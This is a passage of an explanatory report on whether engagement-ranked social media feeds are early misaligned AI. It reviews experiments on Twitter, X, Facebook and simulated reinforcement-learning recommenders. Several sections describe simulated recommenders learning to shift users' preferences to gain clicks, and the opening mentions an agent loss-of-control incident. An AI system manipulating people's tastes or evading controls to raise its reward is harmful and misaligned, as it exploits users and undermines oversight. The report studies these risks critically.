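These objections are not all fully consistent with one another. People who see agents as the real precursor believe that losing control of AI is a serious danger, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this in 2025, calling catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed. The ordinary-technology view also does not imply that feeds do little harm. Narayanan thinks platforms weaken journalism, science and other institutions by rewarding whatever entertains people, and counting visits to extremist channels would not detect that.

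The conflict is clearest over the incident at Hugging Face. Many AI safety researchers regard it as an alignment failure that will become harder to prevent, while many security specialists attribute it to negligence. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and Kapoor agree partly with both groups. They think known methods would have prevented the incident but more capable agents will require better ones. They are only "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

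Later incidents could help to decide between these views. If agents start to defeat well-designed controls, the case that feeds were the wrong place to look for precursors will be stronger, and confidence in institutions will be harder to defend. If good controls hold as agents become more capable, the Hugging Face incident will look more like the early accidents of other industries, and agents, like feeds, will seem less of a precursor.

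## Whether feeds work against what users want and learn to change it

Whether feeds are an early case of misaligned AI or just ordinary software depends partly on claims that researchers can test. Russell's argument contains a weak claim, that engagement is a poor measure of what is good for users, and a strong claim, that feeds learn to change users in ways that make them click more. Studies of real people support a limited version of the weak claim fairly well, but the main experiments on the strong claim used simulated users.

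### What Twitter's ranking amplified

When someone stops to read an angry post, a feed treats that as a sign that they want more like it. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one expressed in words a stated preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two differ on Twitter.

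In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which make up the chronological feed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so if the ranked feed contains more anger, the reason can't simply be that people follow angry accounts.

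The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations, which show how widely scores vary. If scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet above about 68% of the chronological ones, and a difference of 0.06 would put it above about 52%.

| Participants' answers | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
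| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's ranking selected to those in the chronological feed, so the ranking was not working against users' wishes in general. But they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, and political tweets matter most to arguments about polarisation. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so at least for politics, the ranking improved the proxy while making users less satisfied with what they saw.

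Milli and colleagues published their hypotheses before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. One hypothesis failed. Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because a company that wants people to return might favour pleasant content.

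The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. Engagement ranking could therefore change the chronological feed over several years, and a comparison at one moment would miss that part of its effect.

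### Feeds and personal values

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study that compared feeds with people's broader values. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic human values, ranging from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each user's "For You" feed and in the "Following" feed, which contains only posts from accounts the user has chosen.

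X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with posts because they object to them, and to the software counting an angry reply as interest. For example, a vegetarian who argues under a steak video may then see more steak videos.

Stanford HAI reports the direction of this difference but not its size. Some of the difference might exist because "For You" includes posts by strangers. People tend to follow accounts they agree with, so even a random sample of other accounts would probably match their values less well. A comparison of two feeds at one time also can't establish that a feed drifts further from a user's values as its software improves, although Stanford HAI describes the result that way.

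*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) supports a more cautious conclusion. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then re-ranked each participant's feed by the values they wanted to see. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. This suggests that engagement ranking is unrelated to users' values, whereas Epstein's result suggests that it works somewhat against them. Either finding would support the weak claim, but a ranking that is unrelated to users' values is easier to correct, because adding those values might not reduce engagement much.

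### Whether stated wishes are the right standard

Survey answers can be as misleading as clicks, because people may give the answer that makes them look good or make up a preference on the spot. A person's life values also don't reliably predict what they want to read. Someone who values security may want alarming news about burglaries, and someone who values kindness may not want a feed full of stories about it.

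*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) offers a more demanding standard, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a spontaneous wish, such as wanting a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a wish about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. On this view, a feed fails its users when it strengthens desires they would reject on reflection.

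Behaviour is poor evidence of such desires. In Brown's example, a video plays for twelve seconds on a user's screen. The user might like such videos, or might have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time. He might hate it, or might not have watched it at all because his wife was talking to him. Software that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases.

But asking people whether they want more tweets like the one shown doesn't fully reveal their second-order desires either. A man may say yes to jokes about his opponents while wishing he didn't enjoy them. This matters for interpreting the experimental feed that Milli and colleagues built from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less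 hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about the same in both feeds.

A feed based on stated wishes might therefore please its users and still confirm their prejudices. That would be a problem for democracy, but it doesn't count against the weak claim, which is only about what users want. There may be a simple remedy. When a participant rated several tweets equally, Milli and colleagues tried favouring the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and a platform with thousands could probably find more civil posts from the other side.

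An experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, which Brown cites, provides stronger evidence about second-order desires. Participants could set screen-time limits on their phones that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is harder to dismiss than a survey answer because these people gave up something to restrain their future behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from ranking, though, since people may also spend too long on games or messages.

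Brown goes further, arguing that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design because they rely on behavioural signals. That claim is too strong for platforms that also use other information. As Brown acknowledges, no platform ranks posts only by engagement, and a typical formula subtracts points for clickbait or low-quality news. But these corrections mostly reflect the company's judgement of a post, and few users say what they want from their feed.

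The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the weak claim. Engagement ranking on Twitter and X has selected political posts that users wanted less, and posts that fitted their values poorly, but users did not rate the feed as a whole worse. Researchers know much less about other platforms.

### How changing a user could pay

A feed can serve people badly without changing them. The strong claim requires more, and it mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a feed of this kind as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which each choice can affect later ones. It has five parts:

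- The state is the system's record of the user, such as recent clicks.
- The action is the item that the system shows.
- The reward is a number based on engagement, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each new state after the system shows an item.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much later rewards count.

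The system searches for the way of choosing items that maximises the expected value of this sum:

total = first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …

If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and researchers call the system myopic. As γ approaches 1, clicks far in the future count almost as much as the next one.

A platform can't observe a user's tastes directly, so they are not in the system's record. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

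People's hidden tastes affect what they click, and what they see can change those tastes. A system can therefore get clicks either by finding items that suit the user, as its designers intend, or by showing items that change the user's tastes so that later items get more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second "user tampering".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate user clicks on moderate items half the time and on extreme items 30% of the time. Each extreme item has a 20% chance of turning her into someone who clicks on extreme items 80% of the time. The first extreme item gets 0.30 expected clicks. By the second, there is a 20% chance that she has changed, so the expected number of clicks is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40, and it keeps rising with each further extreme item.

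| Items shown | Chance she was still moderate when the last item appeared | Total expected clicks, always extreme | Total expected clicks, always moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 26% | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 13% | 5.77 | 5.00 |

The extreme feed gets fewer clicks than the moderate one over five items but more over ten, because by then the user has probably changed. A myopic system would never show this user an extreme item, since a moderate one is always more likely to get the next click. Only a system that plans far enough ahead gains by changing her. If the sequence had no fixed end, extreme items would be the better choice for γ above about 0.77.

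A system that could tell whether the user had changed could benefit slightly sooner. It could show one extreme item and return to moderate ones if she hadn't changed. Over five items, this would get 0.30 + 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.54 clicks, just above the 2.50 from moderate items alone. Over four items, it would still get fewer clicks than moderate items alone.

The required planning period also depends on how easily people change. If each extreme item had a 5% chance of changing the user instead of 20%, always showing extreme items would get more clicks overall only after 24 items. With these click rates, the system has to plan over a slightly longer period than it takes, on average, for a feed of only extreme items to change the user. If changing somebody's politics takes a year of steady viewing, software that plans a week ahead has no incentive to do so.

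### What simulated recommenders learned

Three research groups have tested whether software will find and use this second way to get clicks. All three used simulated users, so their results show what learning systems do in a simulation where people change according to known rules.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a system that chose 30 political articles for each. The strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing ones. When the system showed users articles from the opposing side, they became more attached to their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies of real social media users, but simplified it heavily.

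The system learned a three-stage strategy. It first tested articles to find out which side the user favoured. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. For the second half of the sequence, it showed mostly articles from the user's own side, which now got more clicks. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including partisan users who were not in its training. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whose tastes it could not usefully change.

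However, a much cruder system did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the sequence, then kept to whichever source had received the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one earned similar rewards. But the similar rewards also suggest that a company might lose little by forbidding the manipulative strategy, if real users resembled the simulated ones.

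Carroll and colleagues studied preference shifts by simulating users whose tastes could move in any direction around a circle. Around two points on the circle, users behaved more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone whose tastes moved there. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users strongly towards one region. A myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

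They then scored the same recommendations by the tastes that users had at the start.

| System | Engagement, by users' current tastes | Value, by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term system had the most engaged users, but they were engaging with things they would not have valued at all at the start. A platform that measured only engagement would rank this system the best of the three. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, which a safety researcher might accept more readily than a company would.

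Carroll and colleagues decided which changes to penalise by comparing users' tastes with their original tastes and with those they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* criticises this standard for ignoring whether people welcome a change. It suggests telling users how a recommendation might change them and asking for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This assumes that the system can predict the change, and the paper accepts that a recommender might instead learn to alter people's wishes about their own tastes.

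Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose experimental conditions in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice. The University of California institute CITRIS was less careful in publicising the research. It announced in a press note that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences", without mentioning that the users were simulated.

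### Short-sighted software with long-sighted results

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that training software to optimise only for the next click doesn't always stop it from learning to change its users. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a system learns to act on. An incentive to change users can exist but remain "hidden" because the training method gives the software no way to benefit from it. A change to the training method may then reveal it.

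They tested this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next round's reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its current reward should always defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners at once and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large enough groups, cooperation often became common. No learner was planning ahead, but those that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their earlier cooperation when the scores were compared, so they were more likely to be copied. In a different test, without any selection between learners, a supposedly myopic learner cooperated most of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so when it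 cooperated, it had usually cooperated the time before as well, and it wrongly credited the reward from that earlier choice to its current one.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news-recommendation service in which showing an article raised a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. Selection among 20 recommenders improved their predictions faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers emphasise that they built the changes in users into the simulation and tested only whether selection increased them.

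The simulation also shows that an audience can become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. If moderate users find a feed unpleasant and leave, those who remain will be more extreme on average and may be easier to predict. Evidence that a platform's user base has become more partisan is therefore not enough to show that the platform changed anyone's views.

One possible remedy is to rotate the learners between groups of users, so that a learner that changes one group doesn't collect all the later benefits. Krueger and colleagues found that this worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation, so a platform could not safely assume it would work on real people.

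### Whether real feeds plan far enough ahead

Social media companies have used reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Carroll and colleagues mention work led by YouTube and Meta that brought significant improvements on real platforms, and Kasirzadeh and Evans give Facebook as an example of a company that has begun to use it. One Facebook project used it to time notifications. This could in principle alter people's habits, but choosing when to notify someone gives software less influence over their politics than choosing everything in their feed.

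Misleading headlines win clicks, as misleading thumbnails did on YouTube, but people who feel cheated may not come back. Companies therefore have an understandable reason to make their software count later visits too, so that it is less likely to promote such headlines. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that this change also creates an opportunity for manipulation that takes many steps. A company might therefore reduce the mismatch between clicks and users' wishes in a way that makes its feed more likely to learn to change those wishes.

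The description that X published in May 2026 doesn't mention planning of this kind. One of the reactions the system predicts is following the author, which affects what the user sees later, but the system does not estimate how a post will change her tastes. On that description, X's main ranking model is much closer to the myopic system in the example than to one that plans ten items ahead.

This is limited reassurance, because X's description is incomplete and other large platforms may work differently. The evidence on YouTube and Meta also mostly dates from 2023 or earlier, and the companies' interest in long-term measures doesn't show what their main feeds optimise for in 2026.

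Even a system that plans ahead would need to learn how what it shows a user now affects what she clicks on months later. In that time she might move house, start a new job or lose interest in politics after an election. Any small gain from changing her would be hard to separate from the effects of such events, while a video that suits her present tastes would earn a click immediately. These difficulties are a reason to doubt that early feeds learned to change people's politics, as Russell's argument suggests they did. They count less against smaller and faster changes, such as getting someone interested in a new series.

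### Selection between tested versions

Platforms also compare versions of their software by showing them to different groups of users and keeping whichever performs better. Suppose a company tests the two feeds from the invented example. One always shows moderate items and the other always shows extreme ones, so neither plans ahead. If the company measures clicks over five items, the moderate feed gets more, 2.50 to 2.32. If it measures them over ten, the extreme feed gets more, 5.77 to 5.00, and the company adopts it.

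Nobody at the company has to know that the winning version changes people, because the engineers see only a higher number. They may have extended the test for a good reason, such as checking that people don't get tired of the new feed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated training and adjustment on real platforms might gradually favour long-term manipulation, even if each model predicts only short-term reactions.

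This is probably the most plausible form of the strong claim for platforms like X, but its conditions are hard to meet. At least one version must change users in a way that increases their later engagement. Each test must keep people on the same version long enough for the increase to appear, and the increase must be large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation. A company that ran two-week tests could still select a version that forms habits quickly, but it would be unlikely to notice an increase that took a year to develop.

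Platforms could test this directly by giving two groups of users different versions of the feed for several months and then moving everyone to the same one. If the groups still behaved differently long afterwards, the earlier feeds would probably have changed them. Researchers would also have to count the people who left each group, because a group could seem to have become more extreme when its moderate users had simply left. Outsiders can seldom run such an experiment, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to allow research that might prove it manipulates its customers.

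### Whether unplanned influence is manipulation

Even if such an experiment found that a feed had changed its users, whether the feed had manipulated them would depend on how manipulation is defined. Carroll, Chan and colleagues identify four elements that definitions use, none of which settles the question alone.

The first is incentive, meaning that influencing people would improve the system's score in training. An incentive is not enough, because a system may never learn to act on it. The second is intent, which here means only that people can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. It doesn't imply that the system is conscious. The third is covertness, the extent to which people don't realise how the system is trying to change them, and the fourth is harm.

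The long-term recommender in the simulations would meet the first two conditions fairly clearly. A version that a company selected because its users clicked more would meet only the first, since neither the software nor its engineers planned to change anyone, so it would count as manipulation only under a definition that doesn't require intent.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably does, because a person who understands an influence and accepts it has been persuaded instead. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* holds that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening. On that view, many people who complain about their feeds and keep scrolling would count as manipulated.

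Harm is the hardest element to judge, because a change caused by the software may still be welcome. Brown mentions a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after streaming services kept recommending stories about women who love women. The recommendations apparently helped her understand herself. But users can also misread recommendations. Someone who sees gay-themed posts because he lives in San Francisco's Castro district may wrongly conclude that the software has detected something about his behaviour. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices and give users more control over them.

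Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change would help, but the change itself may have led them to approve. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest also asking people beforehand, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. People would then answer before the feed could change their minds, but a company that earns money from their time has a clear reason not to ask.

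## Whether feeds polarise the people who use them

A feed might make people more hostile to their political opponents just by showing them a lot of angry posts, even if it hasn't learned to change people. Researchers have tested this on real users since 2020, usually by altering some people's feeds for a few weeks or months and leaving other people's alone. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on affective polarisation, but two later experiments that targeted particular kinds of posts found small effects. These results matter most for the claim that feeds contribute to loss of control by dividing the public.

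### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics experiment on consenting users. Meta's researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, took no payment from the company, and could publish whatever they found. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the resulting papers, the first four of which appeared in July 2023.

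In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. The switch did not significantly change users' affective polarisation, views on issues or political knowledge.

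Some of these changes may have cancelled each other out, since extra political posts might make people more hostile and fewer insults might make them less so. The experiment therefore compares two feeds that each contain some divisive material, and doesn't show what would happen without any.

In another experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This slightly reduced how much people knew about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations, but again had no detectable effect on polarisation.

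*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the "echo chamber" theory that people become more partisan because they hear mostly from their own side. The median American user got about half of their posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

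In an experiment with 23,377 people, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources further down some participants' feeds for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36% of the posts those participants saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation.

One likely reason is that most of the removed posts were not political. Participants with altered feeds saw about 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, instead of 143. Political content makes up about 7% of what a typical user sees, and at that rate the change removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained.

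In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Allcott and colleagues report removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. This did not measurably change polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates either. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at a party's own supporters.

The Meta experiments were large enough to detect small effects, but a small effect over three months could still matter over decades. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that the average gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party grew from about 25 points in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, a rise of 1.08 standard deviations. That averages about 0.026 standard deviations a year, or 0.006 every three months. The smallest change in affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues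 could expect to detect was 0.019 standard deviations. Even if Facebook had caused the whole national rise at a steady rate, three months of its influence would have been too small for them to detect.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that a platform could quickly reduce polarisation by making its feed chronological or showing people fewer posts from their own side. They don't show whether years of using a feed have made people more hostile.

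### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

Facebook's ranking changed during these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, note that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the ranked feed they compared with the chronological one. According to Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, the criticism appeared as a letter in *Science*, which had published the original study.

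Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's.

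This calculation is crude because the fall began on 3 November, nearly six weeks after the experiment started, and the two research groups defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in false claims about the election may have affected their estimate.

The consequences for polarisation are less direct. If the emergency changes also made the ranked feed less divisive, they would have hidden some of its normal effect. The experiment would then show only that a less divisive version of Facebook's feed than usual was no more polarising than a chronological one. The experiments on reshared and like-minded posts are less affected, because the emergency changes applied to both groups, though there may have been less divisive material left to remove. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters, because Meta has not disclosed exactly when it made most of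 the changes or what they did.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Reducing posts from like-minded friends is an imprecise test, since many of those posts, such as holiday photographs, aren't political. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead looked for hostile political posts.

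The researchers used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser for ten days in the summer of 2024. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, a browser extension altered some participants' feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

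| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.15 to +4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Adding and removing hostile posts changed people's feelings in opposite directions, so the two results support each other. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimates. A modest increase in hostile posts changed feelings about as much as removing nearly all of them. Adding hostility might therefore have a stronger effect than removing it, but a larger experiment is needed to establish this.

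People felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed, and angrier and sadder with the more hostile one. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers measured feelings towards the other party the day after the experiment, so they don't know how long that effect lasted. They also recruited during an election campaign, and only included partisans whose feeds were at least 5% political. Less political users might have reacted less.

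The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts can polarise people, but it doesn't show how much X's ranking contributes. That also depends on how many more hostile posts people see because of the ranking. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility towards opponents in 2023. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, however, hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts overall got more than non-political ones.

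### Six months of alternative feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of this kind for much longer, over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Its 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers with a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. Some kept their normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives.

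| Alternative feed | Effect on affective polarisation index |
|---|---|
| Moves up compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | Not significant |
| Does the same, and moves down insults and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Replaces political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about each party | Not significant |
| Replaces political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
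| Adds news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |
| All five combined | −0.027 standard deviations |

The index combined thermometer ratings with a question about being friends with people from the other party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell by about 1.5 degrees. All five feeds moved the index in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though only two of the effects were statistically significant individually.

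Stray and colleagues compare this reduction of 1.5 degrees with the long-run rise in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the alternative feeds reversed about two and a half years of the rise. That comparison may make the effect sound larger than it is. They think users had finished adjusting to the new feeds by the end of the study, so another six months would maintain the reduction, not double it. If the national rise continued, the gap would return to its starting point after two and a half years, but it would still be smaller than with the usual feeds.

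The result is also less similar to Piccardi and colleagues' than it looks. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' figure includes people cooling towards their own. A person who comes to dislike both parties has become less polarised on the second measure, but may not be any easier to govern with.

The alternative feeds slightly increased people's trust in others but had no significant effect on empathy across party lines or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X.

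The study has some limitations. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so participants probably saw a mixture of old and new feeds. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

The study shows that platforms could make their users slightly less polarised without driving them away. This doesn't prove that the existing feeds made them more polarised, because adding high-quality news coverage might reduce hostility even on a platform that had never caused any.

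### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

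Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

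Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of the political opinions the researchers measured, so it did not move people's views back to the left. Affective polarisation did not change noticeably in either direction.

The effect may have been one-sided because people who turned off X's ranked feed still followed the accounts they had found through it. Suppose a woman switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one, sees a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follows him. If she later switches back, she will still see his posts, because the chronological feed shows her everyone she follows.

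Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for each part of this explanation. In the ranked feed, posts by political activists were 27% more common and posts by news organisations 58% less common. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. In the chronological feed, these people would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. The researchers found no such change among people who switched the ranking off.

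This might explain why the Meta experiments, which also switched the ranking off, found no change in political opinions. It is a less convincing explanation for their results on affective polarisation, because Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation even when they switched X's ranking on.

The one-sided effect may have other explanations. The ranked feed was the default, so users who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in personality. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not rule this out. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, so the main result comes from a much smaller group than the full sample. The result also concerns X in 2023, and the company has since replaced its ranking system.

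### Rankings that reward likes and shares

None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding engagement in the ranking, which is what critics of feeds complain about most. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues studied this on their own small news site in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). In 2025 they showed people lists of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it.

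In a first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. They were more likely to click on articles from their own side and on articles near the top. Each step up the list made a click about 9% more likely, which would make the top article about twice as likely to get a click as an equally appealing one at the bottom. People with strong political views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

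A second experiment, with 1,534 people, used these reactions to rank the articles for later participants. The formula was:

points for an article = (1 + η if the reader likes or shares it) × (1 − λ if the ranking is for a different political group)

The reward for a like or share is η, and λ is the degree of personalisation by group (left, centre or right). In the neutral version, both were zero, so every click counted as one point and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other version, η was 100 and λ was 1, so an article that a left-wing reader liked gained 101 points in the left's ranking and none in the others.

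With these settings, people with strong views have more influence. A reader who likes half of what she clicks on adds an average of 51 points per click (1 + 0.5 × 100), while one who likes 35% adds 36. The first reader's favourite articles therefore rise in the list for everyone on her side, including moderates, who then click on them partly because they are near the top.

Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on about 20% more articles from the extreme outlets on their own side than with the neutral version, and on fewer articles from centrist outlets. Clicks by participants in the centre did not change significantly.

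The experiment's settings were extreme, with a like counting for 100 times as much as a click. It tested the reward and personalisation together, but in the researchers' simulations each increased polarisation on its own, and personalisation had the larger effect. The articles covered only controversial subjects such as immigration and vaccination, which make up a small part of most real feeds.

Most importantly, D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read, not how they felt about their opponents. Nyhan and colleagues found that a large change in what people saw had no measurable effect on their attitudes, so reading more extreme articles may not make people more hostile. D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment does show how ranking can make reading habits more extreme without any software planning to change anyone, whereas Russell's argument requires such planning.

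### Long trends and other countries

Americans were becoming more hostile to the other party long before Facebook opened in 2004, so feeds can't have started the trend. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Cable news is another plausible cause. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated in 2017 that it could explain an increase in polarisation about as large as the one in the United States between 2000 and 2008.

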